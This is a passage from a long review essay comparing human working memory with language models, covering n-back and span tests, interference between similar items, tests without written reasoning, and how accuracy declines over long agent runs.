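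GPT-3.5's d′ fell steeply as n rose, to around 1 at 3-back. Gong and colleagues had set a d′ of 1 as the limit of capacity, so they put the model's capacity at about three. They called this "strikingly similar" to the human limit, since people's performance also drops markedly at 3-back. Random symbols around the letters lowered the model's scores, much as distractions lower people's, and scores also fell as n rose when the model had to track an X moving around a grid. Gong and colleagues suggested that the underlying mechanisms in people and the model might be partly alike.

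The agreement on the number three is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same data would have given a smaller capacity with a threshold of 2. GPT-4 scored far higher than GPT-3.5, but because of the cost, nobody tested it beyond 3-back to see where it would fail. *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models* (Zhang, Jian and colleagues, 2024) reported that larger models still had trouble with the n-back and that their scores varied with the wording of the prompt.

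Hu and Lewis suspected that some models failed because they had misunderstood the instructions. They criticised Zhang and colleagues for not checking whether the smaller models understood the task, and for changing the task by showing all the letters at once.

To separate misunderstanding from limited capacity, the researchers had the model name the letter it was comparing with the current one, as in "d and t are different". If the letters so far are t, h, d and the task is 2-back, the right answer names t, but a model doing 1-back names h. Under Gong's scheme, both would have answered "–" and been correct. A model that has misunderstood the task should name the letter one place back every time, while one that has understood it but can't hold enough letters should name the wrong letter in no particular pattern.

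All eight models were perfect at 1-back, but four of them named the right letter at most 22% of the time at 2-back and 3-back. On these harder tasks the worst model, Qwen 1.5 14B, almost always named the letter one place back, even though each test began with a complete worked example. Hu and Lewis also gave models ready-made answers that fitted 1-back, 2-back or 3-back and measured how much probability the model assigned to each. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen still assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers. They then tried to teach it with sequences of only four letters, too few for capacity to be the problem, and corrected it after every attempt. In ten tries, it never got two in a row right.

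GPT-3.5 was in a middle group with Google's Gemma 2 27B and named the right letter about half the time at 2-back. The detailed results for this group come from Gemma, which started with 2-back and drifted into 1-back about halfway through the 24 letters. Because it began correctly, Gemma seems to have lost track of the goal rather than misunderstood the task, which would be a failure of attention control under Engle's theory. So Hu and Lewis have a good case against a capacity of three, but the models in their middle group may still resemble people in a different way.

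The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. Its accuracy fell gradually as n rose, reaching 57% at 10-back. When Hu and Lewis first showed it worked examples of every easier level, it scored 72% at 10-back. Naming the letter is a better measure than classifying letters as "same" or "different", because a model that always answered "different" would be right 67% of the time. Completely misunderstanding the task can't explain Llama's errors, since up to 9-back it still assigned the most probability to answers of the right kind. Hu and Lewis therefore claim only that misunderstanding and drift explain part of the poor scores.

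In another n-back experiment, models had to recite the last two or three letters before answering, and accuracy rose sharply, even in the weakest group. Reciting spelled out what the task required and put the relevant letters next to where the model needed them. It added no information, because every letter was already in the text. People can't recite the letters this way in the n-back because the next one arrives too soon.

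### Better than people at spans, worse at control

The n-back alone is a poor measure of working memory even in people, so de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave models seven tests. Five measured memory: forward and backward digit span, operation span, reading span and the n-back. The flanker task, which used rows of letters, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task measured other kinds of control. In the card task, the model had to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by number, colour or shape, and notice when the rule changed without warning.

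The main comparison used six models from 2024, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The researchers wrote thirty variants of the prompts so that the results would not depend on one wording. The human figures are rough norms from earlier studies.

| Test (share correct) | Six models, lowest to highest | People |
|---|---|---|
| 50 digits forwards | .99 to 1.00 | .00 |
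| 15 digits backwards | .00 to .83 | .00 |
| Operation span | .92 to .99 | .53 |
| Reading span | .66 to .98 | .48 |
| 2-back | .68 to .89 | .91 |
| 3-back | .67 to .85 | .75 |
| Flanker, conflicting letters | about .40 to .60 | .93 to .96 |
| Card sorting, human instructions | .12 to .32 | .77 |

The lead on operation span is weak evidence about capacity, because the sums prevent rehearsal, which a model doesn't need. A score of .99 shows that it can find the right items in its input and copy them out despite the sums in between. Reversing a list is harder, perhaps because a model copying forwards can find the digits it has just written in the original list and copy the next one, whereas the digits of a reversed list don't appear there in the same order. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same difference in 15 frontier models, whose accuracy was nearly perfect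 for forward recall but collapsed for backward recall.

De Langis and colleagues conclude that models have plenty of memory but lack the control to use it. Models do score badly on the two control tests, but it isn't clear that the tests measure control. On flanker trials where the neighbours call for the same answer as the middle letter, a model can score well without knowing which letter is in the middle. On conflicting trials it has to find the middle letter, and accuracy is about half, the same as guessing between two answers. People see at once where the middle is. One reasoning model wrote at length about whether the "middle" might be the third letter rather than the exact centre, which suggests that locating it was part of the difficulty.

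Card sorting raises a similar doubt. Most models did no better than picking one of the three rules at random, which would get about a third of the cards right. When people make mistakes, they often keep sorting by the old rule after it has changed. Models seldom did this, because they had hardly learned a rule in the first place. Spelling out a strategy raised the larger Llama's accuracy from .31 to .50 but barely changed the smaller one's.

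Letting models write out their reasoning helped on the flanker task. The smaller Llama's accuracy on conflicting trials was .47, and a reasoning version of it reached .91, but it used several hundred tokens for a judgement that takes people less than half a second. Reasoning didn't reliably improve memory spans. On card sorting it helped little or not at all, and some models wrote 30,000 tokens without choosing a pile.

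It is harder to say whether models with more memory also had better control. De Langis and colleagues found no human-like correlation between the two, but they tested only six models, whose operation spans all fell between .92 and .99, so there was little variation to correlate. Backward span varied more, and the larger model in each family scored higher on it than the smaller one. The larger model also did better at card sorting once the prompt explained the strategy, though for Gemma the difference was well within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that the abilities rise together with size. According to the abstract in the conference record, larger capacity did not bring better results on problem-solving benchmarks, but the paper's main text contains no such results. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* did find a correlation between backward span and two tests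 of fluid reasoning.

Control may also get worse as tasks get longer. Neuroscience News describes a Stroop test in which GPT-4o got 91% right on very short lists of colour words but 15% on lists of 40. If newer models show the same decline, a score on a short test of control would be a poor guide to performance on a long task.

### Tests with nothing written down

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, reject the n-back as a test of working memory. They argue that it tests the context window, because a model can look back at the earlier letters, and that a proper test must keep the crucial information out of the text. They tried three such tests on 17 models.

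In Number Guessing, researchers ask the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and a scripted reply confirms that it has one. They then ask "Is it 1?" 200 times, each time from that same point in the conversation, and do the same for the other nine numbers. If a person picked a number each time and answered honestly, the proportions of "yes" for the ten numbers would add up to 1. Seven of the 17 models always answered "no", so their total was 0. A total near 1 wouldn't prove that a model had picked a number, since a model that said "yes" at random one time in ten would get the same result. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09, but it scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the score near 1 was probably luck.

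Yes–No Deduction asks the model to imagine an object and then answer up to 250 questions, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so in all 200. Huang and colleagues infer that the models had no object in mind and were trying to stay consistent with a growing list of answers, but their control experiment shows that most of the failures had some cause other than a forgotten object. When every question named the object, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games. Adding the correct rankings of objects by weight, length and so on reduced this only to 145.

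The last test, Math Magic, is a number trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats them to make eight, and then moves and discards numbers over several turns until two remain, which are always equal if the steps are done correctly. Most models that had to answer directly gave two equal numbers in fewer than 6% of trials, and the best did so in 26%. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 100% of trials, o3-mini in 97% and o4-mini in 36%. Even the models that succeeded need not have remembered a choice, because the scripted replies contained no numbers. A model could have picked four when the final question came and worked through every step in writing.

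Baldelli and colleagues prove that a chatbot that sees only the public conversation can't reliably pass this kind of test. For example, a model might be hosting Hangman when the letters guessed so far fit both "cat" and "car". If the player then guesses T, the correct answer is yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the conversation is identical in the two cases, so the model has the same probability of saying yes in both and can't reliably be right in both.

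The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word. A model that always chose "cat" after the same opening could work out the word again at every turn and stay consistent. In Number Guessing, a model that always settled on seven would get a perfect score, but that score would show a fixed habit. Failing the test mainly shows that nothing outside the text carries over between turns, which was already clear from how these systems work.

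### The objection that models are meant to write

Baldelli and colleagues tested what happens when designers let a model write down what it needs to remember. They had four open-weight reasoning models host Hangman and, after four turns, made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether it was one candidate word that fitted the letters so far. To pass, a model had to say yes to its own word and no to the rest.

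The models passed 2 to 12% of the games when their reasoning was deleted between turns and 82 to 98% when it was kept. Short private notes, which the software made the model rewrite every turn, worked about as well (76 to 100%) and took up roughly a tenth of the space. Four existing memory systems barely helped, because they store what appears in the conversation and the secret never appears there.

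The notes weren't enough on their own, because a model also has to use stored information at the right moment. When Qwen3 32B decided for itself when to update its notes, it passed 12% of its games, compared with 92% when updates were compulsory. In a second task, where models played patients with a hidden illness, it passed 18% even with compulsory notes and had a strong tendency to reveal the illness.

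Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection by comparing chain of thought to a calculator. Schools still test arithmetic without calculators because they want to know what pupils can do themselves. The analogy is imperfect because a calculator does the sum for the pupil, while a model produces its own chain of thought by the same process as the rest of its output. Forbidding a model to write is closer to testing pupils on long division without paper. Such a test is legitimate, but it is a poor guide to how pupils will do in an exam that allows paper.

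### How far models get without writing

Testing a model without its chain of thought can show roughly how much it can do in its activations alone. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. They used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in text before answering, then estimated time horizons by fitting the same kind of curve as METR.

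GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a horizon of around 110 minutes on METR's software tasks for o3, which was released a year before GPT-5.5 and could write out its reasoning, run commands and see the results. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to writing alone, but such a large gap in favour of the older model suggests that most of what models achieve on long tasks depends on the text they produce along the way.

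Ward and colleagues estimate that the horizon without written reasoning has doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's horizon. They attribute the difference to progress in written reasoning since GPT-4. Slower growth without written reasoning is plausible, but the 95% interval for their doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's figure.

The three-minute figure is also based on human times that allow for a calculator, paper and pencil, so it doesn't measure silent thought. For some benchmarks, these times are estimates by another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Some questions test knowledge that a model may simply have learned. Ward and colleagues therefore also measured each question by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini needed to solve it. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing any reasoning itself.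 This counts against reading Huang's results as evidence that models can't work on anything internally.

### What a score can show

A high span score shows that a model can find and copy exact information from its input when prompted. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether the score also predicts good reasoning, as it does in people. A model with a high score may still fail to use earlier information unprompted. A span test includes a prompt to recall the information, but the agent that compensated the airline customer had to identify the membership record as relevant without one.

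Low scores are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 93% of the time at 3-back after a long worked example, but only 62% after short practice rounds with feedback, which is how experimenters usually prepare people. A researcher using only the practice rounds would have reported a much smaller capacity for the same model. A low score is reasonable evidence of limited capacity if the model does the same task well with less to remember, keeps attempting the right task, and gets gradually worse as the load grows. GPT-3.5's original scores don't meet that standard. Llama's slow decline towards 10-back comes closest. Every letter was still in the text, so the letters can't have faded. Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, propose that the attention mechanism imposes the limit.

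## Interference between similar items in people and models

Since fading can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B got worse at the n-back as n rose, the problem must be in how the model finds or uses earlier letters. Many psychologists think that interference, or confusion between similar items, limits human working memory more than fading does. That makes interference the best candidate for a cause that people and models share.

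### Why people can hold so little

According to decay theories, an item in working memory fades within seconds unless the person rehearses it. Capacity is then the amount someone can rehearse before the rest fades, and memory should worsen with time even when nothing new comes in. Resource theories suppose instead that all items share a limited resource. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two versions. In the "slots" version, people remember about four items precisely and guess at the others. In the continuous version, the number of items has no fixed limit, but each extra item leaves less of the resource for the rest, so people remember all of them less precisely.

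Interference theories hold that people forget because items in memory disrupt one another, so they don't need to assume fading or a shared supply. *Modeling working memory* (Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2012) simulates this in complex span tasks, where people do sums between the letters they have to remember. A network links each item to a marker for its position in the list and stores all the links on top of one another. Neighbouring markers overlap, so the marker for position three also partly retrieves items two and four. The sums add unwanted links, which the simulation removes whenever there is free time. If this is right, forgetting should depend on the number and similarity of competing items rather than on time.

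*Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (Cox, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early experiment in which people learned a list of adjectives, then spent a fixed period either resting or learning something else. The more the new material resembled the adjectives, the more adjectives they forgot. Decay alone can't explain this, since the same amount of time had passed.

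*What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues, 2016) compared the theories with findings on list length, distracting tasks and the correlations between tests. It concluded that decay is untenable for verbal material, that a shared resource is possible but does not easily explain several findings, and that interference fits best, though it has difficulties too. All four researchers had worked on the interference simulation, so they were not neutral. Defenders of decay have kept publishing evidence for it, though *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* points out that they accept that interference also happens.

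The shape of the decline can't settle the matter. *Limited Short Term Memory Caused by Interference From Similar Items Seen Earlier*, a Neuroscience News article, quotes an abstract that reports a proof that interference alone produces a fixed capacity and can mimic both slots and a continuous resource. The errors people make are more informative. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) showed students two to eight words in a row of frames, then asked which word had been in a particular frame. The choices included words from the list and words that hadn't been on it. Longer lists led to more errors, almost entirely because students picked another word from the same list, which means they still knew which words they had seen but not where each one had been.

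Two of these theories have rough counterparts in a language model. All the positions in a text share a fixed amount of attention weight, so the relevant token may get too little of it. Gong and Zhang proposed something close to this. Or the model may attend to the right token but confuse its content with that of similar tokens, which would be interference.

### Finding the latest value

Psychologists distinguish interference by its direction. Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), in *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, give the example of someone who learns the pair "house–rent" and later "house–lease". In proactive interference, older information gets in the way of newer information, as when the person tries to recall "lease" but "rent" comes to mind. Retroactive interference is the opposite, with "lease" blocking "rent".

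*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests language models for proactive interference. The model reads a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", in shuffled order. Each category gets between 3 and 400 values, and the model then has to give the latest value of each. A nurse does something similar when looking for a patient's current blood pressure on a chart full of earlier readings.

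Accuracy fell in every model, roughly along the line

accuracy ≈ a − b · log₂(n)

where n is the number of values per category, and a and b depend on the model. Every doubling therefore costs about the same, so going from 100 values to 200 does no more damage than going from 10 to 20. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the right category, much as Oberauer's students picked other words from the right list. By 400 values, all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped from perfect accuracy to zero, while the largest still did fairly well.

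Across 30 models, model size predicted resistance to interference, but the length of the context window had no detectable effect (p = .89). Together, the two explained only 26% of the differences in resistance between models.

More values also mean a longer text, so Wang and Sun ran a version in which the stream always had the same length and only the number of categories to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when it had to report two categories and got under 5% right when it had to report all 46. Text length can't explain this drop, and outdated values can't fully explain it, because each category had just as many of them in both cases. Maverick was nearly perfect with two categories even though each had over a hundred outdated values. The cases differed in how many answers the model had to find at once, and we would expect the same drop if those answers drew on a shared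 resource. Wang and Sun describe resistance to interference as a limited resource that every kind of load uses up.

People can also set old information aside on request. Kliegl and Bäuml report that people told to forget a first list recall the second one better. Wang and Sun tried the equivalent with language models by inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category. With 100 values per category, this raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the wrong answers clustered around the values just before the instruction. They got much better results by inserting a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values, an assistant answers, and the user begins a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 values as it normally did on 30 to 45.

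So models can discount old text when it seems to belong to a finished task, but as of May 2025, when these experiments ended, they didn't do it reliably when asked. Wang and Sun cite research in which people's recall levels off as outdated items pile up, and suggest that people unlink old items before taking in new ones. In the models they tested, recall did not level off.

### First value or latest value

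Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of stream but asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. Both questions followed identical sequences, so neither had an easier text. The study produced complete results for 39 models.

With three values per category, the models averaged 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. Chattaraj and Raj scored each model on each question by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. A perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the latest, so proactive interference hurt each of them more than retroactive interference did.

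Chattaraj and Raj call this the reverse of the usual human pattern. In people, the pattern depends on when they are tested. Retroactive interference is stronger soon after learning, but a day later it has shrunk and proactive interference has grown, according to research that Cox and colleagues review. *Encoding contexts are incidentally reinstated during competitive retrieval* reports one exception, a same-day experiment in which 30 people showed proactive interference but no retroactive interference. Nothing happens to a model between reading a text and answering, so the fairest comparison is with people tested immediately, and in that comparison the reversal mostly holds. However, people in these experiments typically learn two partners for a word, compared with three hundred in the model tests.

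The more important result for the idea of a "memory capacity" is that models' scores on the two questions were only weakly correlated, at 0.21, which means they share about 4% of their variance. If each model had a single memory capacity, models with a lot of it should do well on both questions. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the first value (186.4) and almost lowest on the latest (22.0), while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. It would be hard to say which of these two models has the higher memory capacity, because their order depends on which value is needed.

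The correlation between the models' scores on the two tests is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.49. With 200 or more values, scores on the latest value also swung between above 85% and below 5% from one session to the next, and such noise weakens correlations. Even a low correlation wouldn't rule out a shared capacity. Complex span and the n-back correlate at only .20 in people, and psychologists haven't concluded from this that working memory doesn't exist. They combine several tests into factors, which agree much better, but nobody has done this for the models. However, the models' two tests differ only in the question, while complex span and the n-back differ in many ways, so a shared capacity should have been easier to see in the models.

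Some of the scores are also odd. If the area under the curve comes from joining the tested points with straight lines, a model would score 22.0 by being perfect with three values per category and always wrong with ten or more. The model could still find the first of 300 values, so it is strange that it would fail completely at finding the last of ten. It may have had trouble with the question or the answer format. Across all models, 42.5% of the errors on the latest value were responses that gave no value. Five models from three companies also scored exactly 162.5 on the first value, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

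Chattaraj and Raj argue that larger models are better at recalling the first value but not the latest. Model size explained 49% of the variance in scores on the first value and 6% on the latest. But some of the sizes are estimates because companies don't publish them, and the estimates for GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5-nano are both 2.5 trillion parameters. Wang and Sun, however, found that size helped with the latest value. Chattaraj and Raj also attribute the advantage of early values to the design of attention, which lets every later token draw on the early ones. But all 39 models share that design, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly the same on both values, which suggests that training can largely remove the imbalance.

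### What happens inside the model

Finding out whether people and models confuse old values with new ones for the same reasons requires examining the models' internal workings, which is possible when their parameters are public. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' errors lean towards recent items, as people's do, and that models store several items in overlapping form instead of copying only the one they need. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed some of the information about the items' content. Models that did better on these tests also did better on standard benchmarks, either because better memory helps with other tasks or because more capable models do better on tests in general.

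Poorly aimed attention is still a possible explanation, because a model that attends slightly to the wrong place would also confuse neighbouring items. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested the two explanations against each other. Gong had earlier led the first n-back study of ChatGPT and co-written the proposal that attention is the limit, which the new results go against.

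The task was an n-back with 24 letters, including four lures. The prompt gave three solved examples and showed the correct answer to every earlier letter, so a model's mistakes could not affect its later answers. The 15 models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had 70 million to 14 billion parameters.

As expected, performance fell as load increased. The median d′ (the z-score of the hit rate minus that of the false-alarm rate) dropped from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Errors were concentrated on the lures. At 2-back, the median model accepted 79% of lures one place away from the right position, but only 4% of other non-matching letters. Hu and Lewis had found that weaker models drift into an easier version of the task, but this explained few of the errors.

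Gong then looked for the attention heads responsible for the model's answer. A head is one of the attention operations that a model runs in parallel. Gong ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the letter n places back, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. Usually one head had a far larger effect than the rest.

If misdirected attention causes the errors, these heads should give more weight to the right letter's neighbours than to the letter itself when a model misses a real match. In the median model, they did so on only 16% of misses at 2-back and 7% at 3-back. On the other misses, the model answered "no match" even though the heads gave the right letter at least as much weight as its neighbours.

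The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is an exception. Its heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the five that Gong tracked may poorly represent what this model attends to. Even so, the evidence from attention is weakest for the model most like those in use today.

Lures need a different test, because on a lure trial the heads nearly always attend to the lure. Gong argues that this is not a mistake in itself, since the heads search for the current letter and the lure is an earlier occurrence of it. The model then has to determine whether that letter is at the right distance. To test whether it does, Gong trained a simple classifier to tell matches from lures using only the model's activations. Given one match and one lure, the median model's own answers favoured the match 63% of the time at 2-back (chance is 50%),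 while the classifier was right almost every time. The classifier also recognised 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches. The model had computed the position of the matching letter but hardly used it in its answers.

A model may not use information that a classifier can read from its activations, so Gong also changed the activations directly. One change made the most important attention heads put more of their weight on the positions they already weighted most. Another removed half of the information about which letter was at every position except the correct one.

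| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Silence the top ten heads | −0.93 |
| Silence ten random heads | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Remove random information instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the right letter's identity | −1.54 |

The improvement from blurring the other letters came almost entirely from false alarms. Before the change, the median hit rate at 2-back and 3-back was .81 and the median false-alarm rate was .23. The z-scores of these rates are 0.88 and −0.74, so

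d′ = 0.88 − (−0.74) = 1.62

Afterwards the hit rate was .83 and the false-alarm rate was .09, which gives a d′ of 2.29 (0.95 + 1.34). About nine tenths of the gain in d′ comes from the fall in false alarms. The largest single gain was in Qwen2.5-14B at 3-back, where d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the model's 2-back score of 2.42 without help.

Gong explains the difference between sharpening and blurring with a simple model of the decision:

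d′ = (S + β) / √(D + Z)

S is the strength of the true signal, β (a negative number) is how far lures push towards the wrong answer, D is the variance that other letters add, and Z is the remaining noise. With the made-up values S = 3, β = −1 and D = Z = 1, d′ is 2/√2, or 1.41. Removing half of the other letters' content halves β and cuts D to a quarter, which raises d′ to 2.5/√1.25, or 2.24. Sharpening a few heads removes only the small amount of unwanted content that those heads let through, while many other heads and layers still add theirs.

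The comparison is less even than it looks in the table, because Gong had to tell the software which letter was right in order to blur the others, while sharpening didn't use that information. Blurring would also help under either explanation, since a blurred lure would do less harm even if attention slipped onto it. The stronger evidence against badly aimed attention is that sharpening helped so little and that most misses happened with attention in the right place.

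Transformers, the type of network behind these models, don't have to have this limit. Xiong and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer that solved their tasks perfectly. Gong found the same with most ways of encoding position, and the best of these small networks kept a d′ above 6 at every n up to 6. The first layer can copy the letter from n places back to the current position, and the next can compare the two without interference from the other letters. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen have more than enough layers for this, so their limit probably comes from what they learned by predicting text. As far as the training studies show, people can't get rid of their working memory limit by practising one task.

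### How far the likeness goes

People and models both confuse items that resemble each other, and in both cases the best current explanation is that the items compete, rather than that they are lost. But the competition may cause errors at different stages. Oberauer interpreted the students' errors as a failure to maintain the links between words and positions. In Gong's models, the link could be read almost perfectly, but the models did not use it in the decision. The students' brains may also have held links that they failed to use, which behaviour alone can't rule out.

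People and models make only loosely similar errors. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 models with people on the 2-back. Both mistook lures for matches, but the models also called 33% of ordinary non-matching letters a match, compared with 7% for people. People accepted real matches 37 percentage points more often than lures, compared with only 5 points for models. The models Gong tested were much better at rejecting ordinary letters, probably because Gong showed them the correct earlier answers and set a separate threshold for each model.

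The likeness can disappear when the material is less crowded. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gave models ten tasks from research on human memory, and with ordinary instructions they remembered nearly everything. Their memory became more like people's only when the researchers forced the information through an artificial bottleneck. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) found that one such bottleneck, dropping facts at random, gave models a human level of accuracy but not human mistakes. Unlike people, all but the smallest models rarely accepted a false statement as something they had read.

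Nobody has yet shown that interference makes agents fail at long tasks. Gong's largest model has 14 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and a list of 24 random letters is very different from a day's work on a codebase. Interference could plausibly matter in such work, though. An agent that edits a file thirty times may have thirty nearly identical versions of it in its context, only one of which is current. Rereading the file would put the current version at the end of the context, but in Wang and Sun's experiments, placing the correct value last did not prevent interference.

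## How performance worsens during a single long run

In the interference tests, a model answers a question at the end of a long text. An agent instead works through many steps, and each result becomes part of the text that later steps depend on. Longer tasks fail more often even if every step carries the same risk of error, so a lower success rate on them doesn't show that performance worsens during a run. The stronger claim is that step accuracy, the probability of performing one step correctly, drops as the run continues.

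### A running total with planted mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

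A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the total it last reported, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the true total is 60 but the model reported 57, and the next number is −64, then −7 counts as correct. Without this rule, a single error would make every later turn look like a failure.

The main tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

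Accuracy could fall late in a long run because the text is longer or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100 each time. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

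The scoring rule probably didn't exaggerate the effect. A model would lose a point for noticing and correcting an old mistake, but doing so would have required adding up dozens of numbers at once. In a separate test, much larger models answering without written reasoning couldn't reliably add more than six numbers.

Model size affected the two causes differently. When the history contained no errors, larger models did better at turn 100, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. These three still got worse as the share of planted errors rose. So whatever helps a model handle a long text does not also protect it from its own mistakes, which is evidence against a single memory-like limit behind both problems.

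Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training, which rewards a model for predicting how a text continues. A text full of wrong answers will probably continue with another wrong answer. In an incidental observation that fits this explanation, Gemma 3 models stopped writing out their reasoning when earlier turns contained only answers, despite instructions to think step by step.

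The researchers also tested each part of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and adding two numbers. When they had to add given numbers to a running total, accuracy declined slowly over the run, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Baddeley and Hitch's volunteers had similar trouble storing and processing information at the same time, but the models' last totals were still in their text.

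### Whether reasoning protects a model

Qwen3 models can also run in a mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they write out reasoning before each answer. In this mode, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma 3 models for a chain of thought did not eliminate self-conditioning.

The difference could come from training or from whether earlier reasoning stays in the text, because the experiment changed both at once. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than likely continuations. The software also deletes a Qwen3 model's reasoning after each turn, so the model reasons afresh on the next one, whereas the Gemma models had to keep theirs because they would otherwise have stopped reasoning.

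Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words each model could look up and add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. These models are all from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

Reasoning protects models less well against a wrong solution to the problem they are working on. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two failed attempts by other models. They instructed the reasoning models to check each attempt before writing their own solution. On competition mathematics, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, dropped from 52% to 18% on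 problems from a 2024 competition. Frontier models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88% on the same problems and from 88% to 82% on those from 2025.

In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers to make 24, and software can compare the structures of different solutions. Models wrote solutions closer to a failed attempt when they had seen it than when they had not. Telling them that the attempt was wrong did not prevent this, and accuracy still fell on most of the tests.

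Cheng and colleagues compare the effect to anchoring in people, whose estimates stay close to a number they have seen even after they learn it is worthless. The effect also differs from self-conditioning, because the failed attempts came from other models and concerned the same problem. In the running-total task, an old mistake gives no information about the next number. An agent debugging a program resembles Cheng's setup more closely, since its own failed fixes are attempts at the problem it still has to solve.

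### Similar failures in realistic tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether self-conditioning matters outside the laboratory by searching another group's annotations of failed agent runs. They looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake or misjudged their progress because of earlier output. They estimate that such cases made up about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop).

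These percentages are much weaker evidence than the planted errors, because nobody removed the mistakes from the agents' histories to check whether the agents would then have done better. An agent may repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one, or because the action left the page unchanged and the same page leads to the same choice. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 34% of the agents' actions changed nothing in the page's underlying structure. Repeating one action more than three times accounted for 10.4% of failures. The agents succeeded at only 36.4% of tasks even when people wrote the plans, which supports Sinha's view that carrying out a plan is hard in itself.

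*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* uses a benchmark called HORIZON, which takes short tasks that agents could do and lengthens them by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted tasks involving websites, command lines, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms, and failed in 1,995 of 3,132 runs. As tasks got longer, success usually held up at first and then dropped sharply.

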